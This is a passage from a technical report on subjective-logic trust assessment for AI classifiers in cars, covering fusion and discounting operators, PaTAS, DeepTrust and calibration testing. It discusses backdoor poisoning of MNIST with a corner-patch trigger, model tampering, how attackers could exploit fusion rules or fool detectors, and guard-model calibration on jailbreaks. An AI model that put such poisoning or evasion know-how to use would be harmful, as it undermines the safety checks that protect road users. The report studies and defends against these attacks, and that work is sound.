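Suppose the car's trust opinion is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the first detector and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for the second, which is newer, with all base rates at 0.5. Projected trust is then 0.85 for the first and 0.70 for the second. The discounted opinions about the image are (0.68, 0.085, 0.235) and (0.07, 0.56, 0.37), and the degree of conflict is 0.26. The first detector is assigned 39% of the conflict, which lowers its projected trust to 0.76, and the second is assigned 61%, which lowers its projected trust to 0.59. With averaging fusion, these revisions change the opinion about the image from (0.44, 0.27, 0.29) to (0.39, 0.23, 0.38). The projected probability only falls from 0.59 to 0.58, so the main effect is to replace some belief and disbelief with uncertainty.

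Jøsang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with two advisers whose recommendations were true 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. They measured whether an adviser lost more trust when its advice had led to a larger error. The correlation was 0.33 for randomly chosen advisers and 0.77 for a bad adviser paired with a good one. For a good adviser paired with a bad one, it was −0.05, so the revisions to trust were slightly counterproductive.

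Trust revision can create a security problem when an attacker fools a well-tested detector. That detector reports no attack with high certainty, while a newer detector may correctly raise an alarm with less certainty. Trust revision then reduces trust in the newer detector more. It also should not apply to every disagreement. Jøsang and colleagues recommend considering it when sources observe exactly the same situation at the same time and still differ. If one detector looks for stickers and the other for faint digital noise, a sticker should trigger only the first.

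With more sources, it is easier to identify one that disagrees with the rest. *Conflict Handling in Time-Dependent Subjective Networks* extends trust revision to many sources and accounts for the majority's tendency. Like the consistency checks between vehicles, this relies on the majority being right. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) notes that trust-based detection between vehicles often assumes mostly honest senders, and considers trust management models not robust enough against adversarial attacks.

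### Opinions with no uncertainty

An opinion with u = 0 represents infinite evidence, so cumulative, averaging and weighted fusion all discard any uncertain opinion combined with it. When u₁ is 0 in their formulas, the second source's belief disappears from the numerator and u₂ cancels out.

This can easily happen with opinions about countermeasures. The risk-based method gave (0.75, 0.25, 0) for Claim M when the car confirmed both the signature check and the screening. If an independent auditor then finds strong signs of a backdoor and reports (0, 0.95, 0.05), cumulative fusion still returns (0.75, 0.25, 0), so the audit has no effect. Fusing the auditor's opinion with the version that allowed for doubt about the ratings, (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), gives (0.09, 0.87, 0.04).

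A further problem is that the formulas divide zero by zero when two or more sources have zero uncertainty. Van der Heijden and colleagues found that an earlier set of multi-source formulas failed when at least two such opinions were combined with one that had some uncertainty. Their correction avoids the division by zero by combining only the opinions with zero uncertainty, so it still ignores the auditor's opinion.

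Belief constraint fusion handles the example better and gives (0.13, 0.87, 0). But if the first opinion is (1, 0, 0), the auditor's opinion has no effect under this operator either.

Discounting gives the first opinion some uncertainty before fusion, provided the assessor's trust in its source is below 1. The amount of uncertainty strongly affects the fused result. At a trust of 0.95, the opinion (0.75, 0.25, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.24, 0.05), and fusion with the auditor's report gives a belief of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the version that allowed for doubtful ratings. An assessor who adds a little uncertainty only to avoid a division by zero is therefore also deciding how much the other evidence counts.

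### Fewer crashes with several mechanisms

In 2025, Trkulja, Hermann and colleagues tested combined evidence in a study called *Vehicle-to-Everything Trust*. According to the abstract published by Ulm University, they connected a prototype trust assessment system to a simulation of cooperative adaptive cruise control, in which cars use data from other vehicles to keep their distance. They ran three types of data injection attack, which feed false data to the cars. When the prototype combined evidence from several security mechanisms, there were 86% fewer crashes than with a single mechanism, such as a misbehaviour detector.

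Crashes are a more meaningful measure than detection accuracy because they show whether the car acted on the evidence in time. Using several mechanisms instead of one reduced crashes by 86%. The comparison does not show how much of this gain came from the way the prototype combined opinions, since having more mechanisms also helps. Suppose each of three mechanisms catches 90% of one type of attack and none of the other two, and the three types are equally common. One mechanism alone misses 70% of attacks, while all three together miss 10%, which is also an 86% reduction. A rule that rejects data after any alarm would achieve this without subjective logic.

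Covering different attacks should also benefit AI systems. An image detector cannot detect that someone replaced the model file before the car loaded it, and a signature check does not cover stickers on road signs. A classifier with both countermeasures is better protected than one with two image detectors.

The benefit of fusing opinions about the same claim is less certain. A vehicle can check a received message against its own sensor readings or a report on the sender's software, and these checks are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Detectors of manipulated images all work from the same image, so they are more likely to miss the same attacks. To measure the benefit for the road-sign classifier, testers would have to attack it through the training data, the model file and the camera image. They would then compare the combined opinion with the best single countermeasure and with the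 rule that rejects an image after any alarm. If the combined opinion did no better than that rule, its only advantage would be that it records the remaining uncertainty.

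## Carrying trust from data and model to a prediction

An assessor often receives an opinion second-hand. For instance, when a supplier's detector reports on an image, a car's software has to determine how far to trust that report. The same problem arises inside a neural network, because each prediction depends on the input pixels, the parameters learned in training and the training labels, any of which may be unreliable.

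Trust networks represent these dependencies as a graph. Some arrows stand for trust in a source, and others for a source's opinion about the claim. Discounting combines the opinions along one path, and fusion combines the results where several paths meet.

### Discounting a report

The simplest form of discounting multiplies the reported belief and disbelief by the assessor's belief in the source. If the trust in the source is (bₜ, dₜ, uₜ) and the source reports (bₛ, dₛ, uₛ), the result is:

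b = bₜ × bₛ

d = bₜ × dₛ

u = 1 − b − d

Suppose the car's trust in a detector is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the detector reports (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for Claim I, "this input was not manipulated". Discounting the report by that trust gives (0.72, 0.04, 0.24), with most of the doubt about the detector now counted as uncertainty about the image.

The variant in PaTAS and in trust revision multiplies by the projected probability of the trust opinion instead of its belief. A third variant assumes that a distrusted source reports the opposite of the truth, so it swaps belief and disbelief to the extent that the assessor distrusts the source. With the same report and a base rate of 0.5 for trust in the detector, the results are:

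| Trust in the detector | Multiply by belief | Multiply by projected probability | Reverse distrusted reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly trusted (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.72, 0.04, 0.24) | (0.765, 0.0425, 0.1925) | (0.725, 0.13, 0.145) |
| Unknown (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.45, 0.025, 0.525) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Compromised (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) |

The middle row matters most for security. Multiplying by the projected probability gives an unknown source half credit, which is reasonable for a new part from a supplier with a good record but dangerous where anyone can add sources. Cumulatively fusing ten reports from unknown sources gives (0.85, 0.05, 0.10), so an attacker could create strong belief by adding ten sources. Multiplying by belief leaves the result at (0, 0, 1).

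Reversing a compromised source's reports is rarely safe. It works only if the reports are always false, and an attacker who knows they will be reversed can make the source send true ones.

### When the source is compromised

Both of the usual rules yield pure uncertainty when the assessor knows that a source is compromised, so the projected probability equals the base rate. With a base rate of 0.99 for Claim I, the car would still assign a 99% probability to the image being clean.

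That is correct if the compromise is unrelated to the image. A detector that failed after a bad update provides no information, so neither belief nor disbelief would be justified. But an attacker may have taken over the detector to get manipulated images past it. If half the images that arrive during such a takeover are manipulated, the right base rate is 0.5. The assessor should therefore use deduction to treat the compromise as evidence about the claim, as well as a reason to ignore the report.

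Discounting can also hide danger if the assessor applies it to the wrong claim. If someone has tampered with the model, the target claim "the model was not tampered with and the input was not manipulated" is false. Conjunction correctly gives (0, 1, 0), whereas discounting the image opinion by trust in the model would give (0, 0, 1). Discounting suits a claim such as "this is a stop sign", because a tampered model's output is unreliable but the sign may still be a stop sign.

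### Scoring the training data

An assessor must form opinions about the training data before carrying trust from the data to a prediction. *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) treats the claim that a dataset is not biased as a conjunction of two claims, that the data are accurate and that they are representative. Its experiments cover only one aspect of representativeness, whether all classes have similar numbers of examples.

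The dataset has more than 50,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. If the classes were equal in size, each would have about 2.3% of the images. The first method counts a class as balanced if its share is within 2 percentage points of this figure. It sets the uncertainty separately, by comparing the size of the dataset with the number of examples the model needs according to learning theory.

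The original dataset scored (0.50, 0.11, 0.39). After the researchers added synthetic examples of the rarer signs, it scored (0.64, 0, 0.36), and the gap in accuracy between warning signs and other signs narrowed from 5.2 percentage points to less than 4. Overall accuracy stayed at about 95%.

The tolerance is so generous that a class with 0.33% of the images and one with 4.3% both count as balanced, although the second is 13 times as large. Ouattara and colleagues chose 2 percentage points because the score barely changes for tolerances near that value, but a stable score can still be wrong. They also note that imbalance may reflect how often each sign occurs on real roads.

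Their second method suits data from many contributors. It measures how evenly each contribution covers the classes and counts the contribution as one observation for or against balance. In a test with 100 simulated manufacturers, belief fell linearly as more contributions lacked warning signs. With the first method, it fell slowly until about 60 contributions lacked them, and then sharply. Counting contributions can mislead, however. If one manufacturer supplies only city signs and another only motorway signs, each contribution counts against balance, even though the pooled data could be perfectly balanced.

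An attacker can also poison a balanced dataset. Relabeling 100 stop signs as speed limit signs and 100 speed limit signs as stop signs leaves the class sizes unchanged.

#### Opinions about labels

*Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues) scores each label by counting the annotators who agree and disagree with the majority. If 46 of 50 people agree on a label, the usual formula with W = 2 gives a belief of 0.885, a disbelief of 0.077 and an uncertainty of 0.038. On CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for small photographs in ten classes, average belief rose from 0.69 with five annotators per image to 0.92 with 50, while uncertainty fell from 0.29 to 0.04.

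The reported correlation of −1.00 between belief and disagreement follows from the formula, because when the number of annotators is fixed, belief is proportional to the share who agree. The correlation doesn't show that labels with higher belief are more likely to be correct, because 50 people can all misread the same blurred image.

The votes would be more useful against poisoning if the assessor scored the label stored in the dataset instead of the majority's label. Suppose 46 of 50 annotators chose "stop" and four chose "yield", and an attacker later changed the stored label to "yield". The opinion about the stored label would be (0.077, 0.885, 0.038), which would expose the change as long as the attacker couldn't also alter the votes.

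### How PaTAS works

PaTAS runs alongside a neural network, which consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. PaTAS has a trust node for every neuron, and the nodes work as follows:

1. The node takes an opinion about each of the neuron's inputs. In the first layer, these inputs are features such as pixels.
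2. It discounts each opinion by the projected probability of the trust in the corresponding weight.
3. It combines the discounted opinions by averaging fusion and passes the result to the next layer.
4. For a particular prediction, PaTAS can keep only the nodes of neurons that were active, which gives an opinion about the path the computation took.

Suppose a neuron has two fully trusted inputs, and the projected trust is 0.9 for the first input's weight and 0.6 for the second's. Discounting gives the opinions (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0.6, 0, 0.4). Averaging fusion then gives (0.84, 0, 0.16), which is closer to the first opinion because the first represents more evidence.

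The size of the weights makes no difference here, so a pixel that the classifier practically ignores can affect the trust result as much as one that decides the prediction. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a full remedy to future work.

#### Updating trust in the weights

Every weight starts at (0, 0, 1). The network processes the training data in small batches, and after each batch the training algorithm calculates a gradient for every weight. The gradient determines how strongly the algorithm corrects that weight.

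For each neuron, PaTAS counts small gradients as positive evidence and large ones as negative evidence. If two of a neuron's 16 incoming weights have large gradients, the opinion is (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). Deduction moves this opinion towards uncertainty if the labels in the batch are doubtful. PaTAS then averages the result into the trust in each weight.

In the last step, PaTAS takes the lower belief and the higher disbelief from the opinions about the input and the labels. For example, an input opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1) and a label opinion of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) give (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). PaTAS then conjoins the result with the trust in the weight, so bad data lower trust in the weight even if training runs smoothly.

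The gradient count is based on the idea that trusted data do not support a weight's value if they keep causing large corrections to it after the rest of the network has settled. But large gradients can also come from the training schedule or from random variation between batches. Ouattara and colleagues therefore claim validity only for trust in whole classes and paths, not in a single weight.

The boundary between small and large gradients also affects the result. In a test on tumour data with fully trusted inputs and labels, belief in the output was 0.88 with a boundary of 0.1 and 0.62 with a boundary of 0.01. The developers recommend doing a reference run with trusted data on the same architecture, then looking for drops relative to that run.

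### Accurate predictions with little support

The tumour test used 569 samples with 30 measurements each. The researchers damaged the measurements or labels and supplied opinions that reflected the damage. With fully uncertain measurements and trusted labels, belief was 0.32, although the network still classified 96% of test samples correctly. The two figures can differ because a PaTAS opinion measures reliable support, not the probability of being correct.

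Disbelief had a stronger effect than uncertainty. Belief in the output was 0.28 when both measurements and labels had the opinion (0, 0, 1). It fell to 0.11 when both had (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and to zero when either was fully distrusted. This is partly because the conjunction operator accumulates disbelief. Conjoining a hundred opinions, each with a disbelief of 0.01, would give a disbelief of 0.63.

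For the poisoning test, the researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They altered a third of the training images by switching the labels of 6s and 9s and adding a small patch in the top left corner. PaTAS received opinions that marked the patch and the switched labels as distrusted. The trained network gave these results for fully trusted inputs:

| Test images | Accuracy | Opinion |
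|---|---|---|
| Clean 3s | 98.0% | (0.884, 0, 0.116) |
| Clean 6s | 97.6% | (0.503, 0, 0.497) |
| 6s with the patch | 1.0% | (0.503, 0, 0.497) |

The lower belief for clean 6s is useful because accuracy on clean images does not reveal that poisoned data affected this class. The gap was stable over ten training runs. But the opinion is the same for clean and patched 6s, so the user cannot tell from it which image triggers the attack. Assigning distrust to the patch pixels in PaTAS changed the opinion only to (0.493, 0.011, 0.496).

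The disbelief is zero because discounting turns distrust in a weight into uncertainty, as it does with distrust in a compromised detector, so a fully trusted input can never lead to disbelief in the output. With a base rate of 0.99, the projected probability for the poisoned class would be 0.995. Anyone using PaTAS to look for poisoning should therefore check belief and uncertainty directly.

#### An audit of the training labels

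Ouattara and colleagues also used trust in the weights to audit training data. They gave wrong labels to 10%, 30% or 50% of the MNIST training images, then passed a fully trusted input through the trust nodes. Belief was 0.998 for the network trained on clean labels and about 0.68 for each of the other three. With 10% wrong labels, test accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 94.7%.

The audit requires no test data, but it can't distinguish slight from severe corruption. A simpler measure is how often the training labels contradict the network's confident predictions. It gave 9.9%, 28.8% and 46.1%, close to the true rates, but it requires access to the training data. PaTAS also produced graded results when the researchers supplied label opinions that reflected the true error rate, but an auditor would not normally know that rate.

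The researchers describe the label opinions as fully uncertain. With a base rate of 0.5, the published update rule would then limit the projected trust in any weight to 2/3, and belief after two layers to 4/9, or about 0.44. The audit figures of 0.998 and 0.68 both exceed this limit, so the labels seem to have been given more trust than the description suggests. If the labels in the clean run were trusted more than those in the other runs, part of the drop would come from the supplied opinions rather than the corruption.

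### Where the detection of unusual inputs comes from

The latest version of the PaTAS paper, from October 2026, includes a way to estimate input opinions from clean training data. The method records each pixel's average value and usual spread. A pixel in a new image provides negative evidence if it differs from its average by more than the usual spread, and pixels that hardly vary in the training data get more weight.

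The table compares PaTAS with several other methods by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen unusual image as more suspicious than a normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Softmax confidence is the classifier's own probability for its answer. Deep nearest-neighbour detection checks how close an input is to training examples in the network's hidden layers.

| Method | Clothing shown to a digit classifier | Corrupted digits | Digits shown to a clothing classifier |
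|---|---|---|---|
| Input opinions alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.481 |
| Full PaTAS score | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.781 |
| PaTAS with every input fully trusted | 0.896 | 0.639 | Not tested |
| Deep nearest neighbour | 0.994 | 0.588 | 0.973 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.883 | 0.631 | 0.805 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.883 | 0.547 | 0.767 |

Ouattara and colleagues attribute the detection to the input opinions, and the third row supports this explanation. Without those opinions, PaTAS does about as well as softmax confidence. In the first two tests, carrying trust through the network made detection slightly worse than using the input opinions alone.

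The last column shows how the input opinions can fail. Digits are mostly black, and black pixels are common in pictures of clothing, so no single pixel looks unusual. The full score does better because it also includes the classifier's confidence. But on a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the full score dropped to 0.201 in the same test, meaning it usually rated the unusual images as more trustworthy. Ouattara and colleagues say users must not rely on it to filter such inputs.

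The method also detected the patch on poisoned digits with an AUROC of 1.000, without prior knowledge of the trigger. This was an easy case because the corner of a digit image is almost always black. Estimating the usual pixel values from the poisoned training set instead of clean data lowered the AUROC to 0.73 for one class and 0.67 for the other.

Detecting corrupted inputs is much harder with road signs. On German traffic-sign images, detection was close to chance, at 0.545, because the same pixel may show sky, a tree or part of the sign. This failure was predictable from the training data, in which no pixel had a narrow enough range of values to reliably indicate corruption. For the road-sign classifier, it would make more sense to supply PaTAS with opinions from the car's tested image detectors. Without them, PaTAS does not cover evasion attacks, which are outside its threat model.

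### DeepTrust

*There Is Hope After All* (Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan, 2020) had already introduced DeepTrust, a framework that propagates opinions through neural networks. DeepTrust gives each output neuron two opinions and averages them. The forward opinion comes from the inputs and weights. The backward opinion comes from the trust in the labels and from how often the neuron's output was close to the correct answer during training.

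DeepTrust combines the opinions about inputs and weights by conjunction, whereas PaTAS discounts one by the other. Suppose the input is fully uncertain and the trust in the weight is (0.9, 0, 0.1), with base rates of 0.5. Discounting gives (0, 0, 1), but conjunction gives (0.30, 0, 0.70), so belief appears without any evidence about the input. Cheng and colleagues welcome the finding that networks trained on fully uncertain data can still earn some belief, but for security, PaTAS's result is safer.

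Their own figures illustrate the problem. In a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, the projected probability was 0.78 with clean MNIST labels, 0.61 with 10% of the labels altered, and 0.50 with 20% altered. It stayed at 0.50 as the share of altered labels rose to 100%, while accuracy fell to 36%.

They also applied DeepTrust to a network that had wrongly predicted a Clinton victory in the 2016 US presidential election, and obtained a trust of 0.21 in that prediction. But they calculated this using the actual election results, so the example doesn't show that DeepTrust would have given a warning beforehand.

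Ouattara and colleagues did not include DeepTrust in their comparison because it has no public implementation, so there are no figures for the two systems on the same task.

DeepTrust's developers, Cheng, Sun and colleagues, point out two of its limits in *Trustworthiness Evaluation and Trust-Aware Design of CNN Architectures* (2022). It gives all weights the same opinion, and it requires opinions about the data in advance. Their later method, for convolutional networks, derives a separate opinion for each weight from that weight's gradients, an idea that PaTAS also uses.

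The successor can also use trust to change the prediction. Many image networks shrink an image by keeping the largest value in each small window, but the successor can keep the most trusted value instead. This raised accuracy on noisy photographs from about 34% to between 48% and 51%, and slightly lowered it on clean ones. But if the location of the noise is unknown, the method sets belief in each pixel equal to its brightness, so a white sticker on a road sign would start with full belief.

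### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a classifier to output amounts of evidence for each class instead of ordinary probabilities. It adds one to the evidence for each class and calls the total S. With K classes, the uncertainty is:

u = K / S

The method uses a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two alternatives. With 43 kinds of road sign, the uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence. With 387 units of evidence, the total strength S is 387 + 43 = 430, and u falls to 43/430 = 0.1.

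The network generates this evidence itself, so a poisoned network could produce ample evidence for the attacker's chosen class. Ouattara and colleagues group the method with others that use only the output. In their tests on a convolutional network for digits, it was the best method for separating correct from incorrect answers on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.996, but its AUROC for detecting corrupted images was only 0.527. It can help find likely mistakes under normal conditions, but it cannot replace evidence about the data or the model.

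### Language models

Ouattara and colleagues have not tried PaTAS on large language models. They leave to future work both transformers, the networks behind these models, and attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. The deepest network they tested was a seven-layer image classifier. The DeepTrust papers also tested only classifiers.

PaTAS stores an opinion for every weight, which roughly triples the memory required. In its current form, it also slows training from about 2,200 steps per second to 7. Its developers regard the slowdown as an engineering problem and can calculate the trust values after training. An outside customer could not use PaTAS on a supplier's model, because it requires access to the weights and gradients.

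Another difficulty is that belief can fall sharply in deep networks. If the projected trust in every weight were 0.9, a fully trusted input would have a belief of 0.81 after two layers but only 0.005 after 50. Connections that skip layers would reduce the decline, but interpreting the final number would still require a trusted reference run. For a large language model, that would mean training a second model on data known to be clean.

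It is also unclear where the initial opinions would come from. Language models learn to predict the next word, so the text supplies the labels, and trust in a label would have to come from trust in the document's source. The pixel method doesn't carry over to prompts because no position in a prompt has a usual word. PaTAS would also give an opinion about each word, while a user needs one about the whole answer. Conjoining the opinions about 500 words, each with a projected probability of 0.99, would give a projected probability below 0.01, and averaging them could hide a single word that an attacker had changed.

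## Checking the trust estimate against measured trustworthiness

Testers can check a trust opinion because it implies a prediction. If a car assigns a projected probability of 0.90 to Claim I, "this input was not manipulated", for each of many images, about 90% of those images should be clean. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. To measure it, testers need a source other than the countermeasures to establish whether each image was manipulated.

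### Where the truth comes from

For Claim I, testers can manipulate some of the images themselves, record which ones, and run the countermeasures on the whole set. Vehicle researchers do the same in simulation. In June 2026, Hermann and colleagues presented *VeReMi NextGen*, a dataset of messages between vehicles. According to the abstract on Ulm University's website, it covers 15 types of attack in city and motorway traffic. The researchers generated the attacks, so they know which messages are false.

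Claim M, "the model was not tampered with", is harder to test. A car has one model, and testers can't tell from a single outcome whether a probability of 0.71 was right, so they need many models. A red team, which attacks a system with its owner's permission, could poison the training data of some models, alter the files of others and leave the rest alone. The assessor would then score each model without knowing which is which. This tests the scoring method rather than the particular model in the car, and the sample is small because models are expensive to train.

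Later incidents also reveal the truth, but only about attacks that somebody notices. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the detector flagged 90 of the 100 manipulated ones. If investigators look only at flagged images, they will record the other 10 as clean, and the detector will seem to have been right about all 9,415 images it passed. To find the misses, they have to inspect a random sample of the passed images. Only about 1 in 940 of those is manipulated, so the sample has to be large.

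Some claims can't be calibrated because they have no observable outcome, so there is no frequency to compare with the probability. PaTAS, for example, gives opinions on whether a quantity "is supported by reliable evidence", and no event shows that a belief of 0.68 was too high or too low. Researchers can corrupt the data and check that belief falls, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would pass that test just as well as a fall to 0.7. An assessor who needs calibration has to choose a claim that testers can settle, such as "the classifier labels this image correctly".

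### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. Testers sort the opinions into groups with similar projected probabilities. In each group, they compare the average probability P with f, the share of cases in which the claim was true. They then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |f − P|

Here n is the number of opinions in a group and N is the total. The Brier score, which doesn't use groups, is the average of (P − y)² over all opinions, where y is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better for both measures.

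Suppose testers run 100 images through the car, 30 of them manipulated, and the car gives three different opinions about Claim I, all with a base rate of 0.5:

| Opinion | P | Images | Clean images | Share clean | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) | 0.90 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0 | 5.4 |
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.60 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.2 |
| (0.10, 0.70, 0.20) | 0.20 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 4.4 |

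The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04. The squared errors add up to 15, so the Brier score is 0.15.

The ECE depends on the grouping. If the testers put the last two rows into one group, its average probability would be 0.40 and its share of clean images would be 16/40, also 0.40. The ECE would drop to zero because the car's probabilities are too high for one set of images and too low for the other by the same amount.

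A low ECE doesn't show that the opinions are useful either. If the car ignored its detectors and gave every image a probability of 0.70, the ECE would be zero, since 70 of the 100 images are clean. The Brier score would rise from 0.15 to 0.21, because it also penalises probabilities that don't separate clean images from manipulated ones. In the table, miscalibration accounts for only 0.004 of the 0.15 Brier score.

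When attacks are rare, the Brier score can look excellent even if the car detects nothing. If 1 image in 100 is manipulated, for example, a constant probability of 0.99 scores 0.0099. Testers should therefore compare the score with that of the best constant forecast. *ProbGuard* (2026), which describes a method for estimating how likely a language model's answer is to be unsafe, reports a Brier score of 0.0141 and an ECE of 0.0249 for one model on one dataset. With yes/no outcomes, a constant forecast would match that Brier score if about 1.4% of the answers were unsafe, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of unsafe answers.

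### Good averages and bad attacks

Opinions can be well calibrated overall and badly wrong for one kind of attack. Take the earlier image detector that misses 10% of attacks overall, but 3% of familiar ones and 73% of a newer kind. If 1 image in 10 is manipulated and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the outcomes depend on the mix of attacks:

| Attacks in the test | Images manipulated after an alarm | Images manipulated after silence |
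|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths familiar, one tenth newer | 67% | 1.2% |
| Familiar only | 68% | 0.3% |
| Newer only | 38% | 7.9% |

An assessor who calibrates the opinions on the mixture will estimate that 1.2% of silent images are manipulated. This estimate is correct until attackers switch to the newer kind, which makes the true share almost seven times as high. Liebherr and colleagues apply a suitably strict standard to trust in general, calling it calibrated only when it matches the system's trustworthiness for all users and all scenarios.

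When testers split the results by type of attack, they should mix each type with the same clean images and state the proportion, as in the table. If they assessed Claim I on manipulated images alone, the claim would be false every time, and even perfectly calibrated opinions would look wrong.

In tests, the calibration of language models has varied widely. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models that classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, on 12 public datasets. For prompts, Llama-Guard's ECE ranged from 9.0% on one dataset to 68.1% on a set of harmful requests. Part of the 68.1% may come from testing harmful requests without harmless ones, but results also differed greatly among the other datasets. WildGuard had the best average ECE over the prompt datasets, at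 14.4%.

A guard model's calibration also depends on which model wrote the text it judges. When the guard model HarmBench-Mistral judged answers from ten other language models, its ECE was 3.0% for answers from Qwen and 30.1% for those from Solar. A customer who replaces the language model that a guard checks therefore has to repeat the calibration test, even if the guard stays the same.

Liu and colleagues also tested jailbreak prompts, which use tricks to get round a model's safety training. WildGuard classified these well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. If both figures follow the usual definitions, most of this calibration error must be underconfidence. An F1 score of 92.8% means at most about 13% of the classifications are wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers. An assessor who turned WildGuard's probabilities directly into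 opinions would therefore often state too little disbelief in prompts that WildGuard had correctly identified as attacks.

Liu and colleagues found that guard models, including WildGuard, tend to be overconfident on ordinary prompts. They reduced miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant chosen on labelled examples. This moves all probabilities either towards 50% or away from it, so no single constant can correct both overconfidence on ordinary prompts and underconfidence on jailbreaks.

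### Checking the uncertainty

ECE and the Brier score use only the projected probability P, so they don't measure whether the uncertainty u is right. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* distinguishes how much of an opinion is committed to belief or disbelief from how precise that commitment is. The precision corresponds to the width of the Beta distribution, and testers can check it by measuring coverage. If each opinion implies a range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, about 95% of those ranges should contain it.

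For the image detector, a coverage test could work as follows:

1. Testers choose 20 kinds of manipulation and show the detector ten images of each.
2. They form an opinion about each detection rate and calculate the middle 95% of its Beta distribution. For nine detections in ten, with W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, this runs from about 0.59 to 0.98.
3. They measure each detection rate again with a few thousand images and treat the result as the true rate.
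4. They count how many of the 20 ranges contain it.

If the ranges are sound, an average of 19 out of 20 will contain the true rate. The count will be 16 or lower less than 2% of the time, so such a result would suggest that u is too low or the base rate is misleading. All 20 will contain the true rate about 36% of the time, so a test of this size can't show that the ranges are too wide.

Counting repeated images as independent observations can make a 95% interval contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time. Suppose a detector with a true detection rate of 80% is tested on ten signs, with a hundred video frames of each, and it detects a given sign in either all of its frames or none. An assessor who treats the 1,000 frames as independent will report an interval about 5 percentage points wide. That interval contains the true rate only if the detector flags exactly eight of the ten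 signs, which happens 30% of the time.

The range from b to 1 − d is unsuitable for this test because it covers too little of the Beta distribution, only 57% for nine detections in ten.

A coverage test also doesn't suit opinions whose uncertainty has another meaning. In the opinion about Claim I after silence, u mostly reflects missed attacks, so testers can only compare P with the outcomes. They can still check coverage one step earlier, for the opinion about the detection rate.

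Combining opinions can introduce further errors in u, because subjective logic's operators only approximate the spread of the result. According to *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*, the final uncertainty in a chain of operations can depend on the order of the inputs. The paper's alternative tracks how the quantities vary together at every step. An assessor who keeps the standard operators should test the coverage of both the combined opinion and its inputs.

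### How much a test without failures can show

Suppose the detector flags all of 300 manipulated images, and the trials are independent. If the true miss rate were p, the probability of no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A miss rate of about 1% is therefore still compatible with the perfect result at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, although this is too high for very small tests:

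| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single miss in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Testers also have to spread the trials over the attacks of interest. If they divide 300 trials equally among 15 types of attack, each type gets only 20, and a miss rate of 14% remains possible for any type. If the 300 images are frames of ten signs, the limit may be as high as 26%. If a red team tampers with 20 models and the countermeasures catch every one, the limit is also 14%.

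The usual opinion formula, with W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, turns 300 successes into (0.993, 0, 0.007). The projected probability is 0.997, which suggests a miss rate of 0.3%, but this is an average estimate, not an upper limit. The Beta distribution behind the opinion gives an upper limit of 1%, the same as the calculation above. A base rate of 0.99 would lower that limit to about 0.015%, but only because it assumes the detector was already very good before anyone tested it.

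Small samples also make calibration errors hard to interpret. In the table of 100 images, the two gaps of 0.10 each come from a group of only 20 images. Chance alone often produces gaps of that size in such small groups, so the ECE of 0.04 does not prove that the opinions are miscalibrated.

### Turning calibration error into an opinion

*Quantifying Calibration Error in Neural Networks through Evidence-Based Theory* (Ouattara, Krontiris et al., 2024) proposes a method that expresses a classifier's calibration as an opinion. For each class, the method sorts the predicted probabilities into ten clusters, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and represents each cluster by its midpoint. In each cluster, the number of cases that actually belong to the class counts as positive evidence, and the difference between this number and the number predicted by the midpoint counts as negative evidence. Adding the evidence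 from all clusters and classes gives one opinion about the network.

For example, if 100 predictions fall in the top cluster, the midpoint of 0.95 means that 95 should be right. If only 76 are right, those count as 76 units of positive evidence, the shortfall of 19 counts as negative evidence, and the opinion is (0.78, 0.20, 0.02).

The researchers tested the method throughout training on two image classifiers, one for MNIST's handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10's small photographs, with and without temperature scaling. Without scaling, belief in the CIFAR-10 network fell from about 0.7 to 0.48 after 20 passes through the training data, as the network became overconfident. With scaling, belief settled at about 0.7. The method therefore responds to miscalibration in the right direction.

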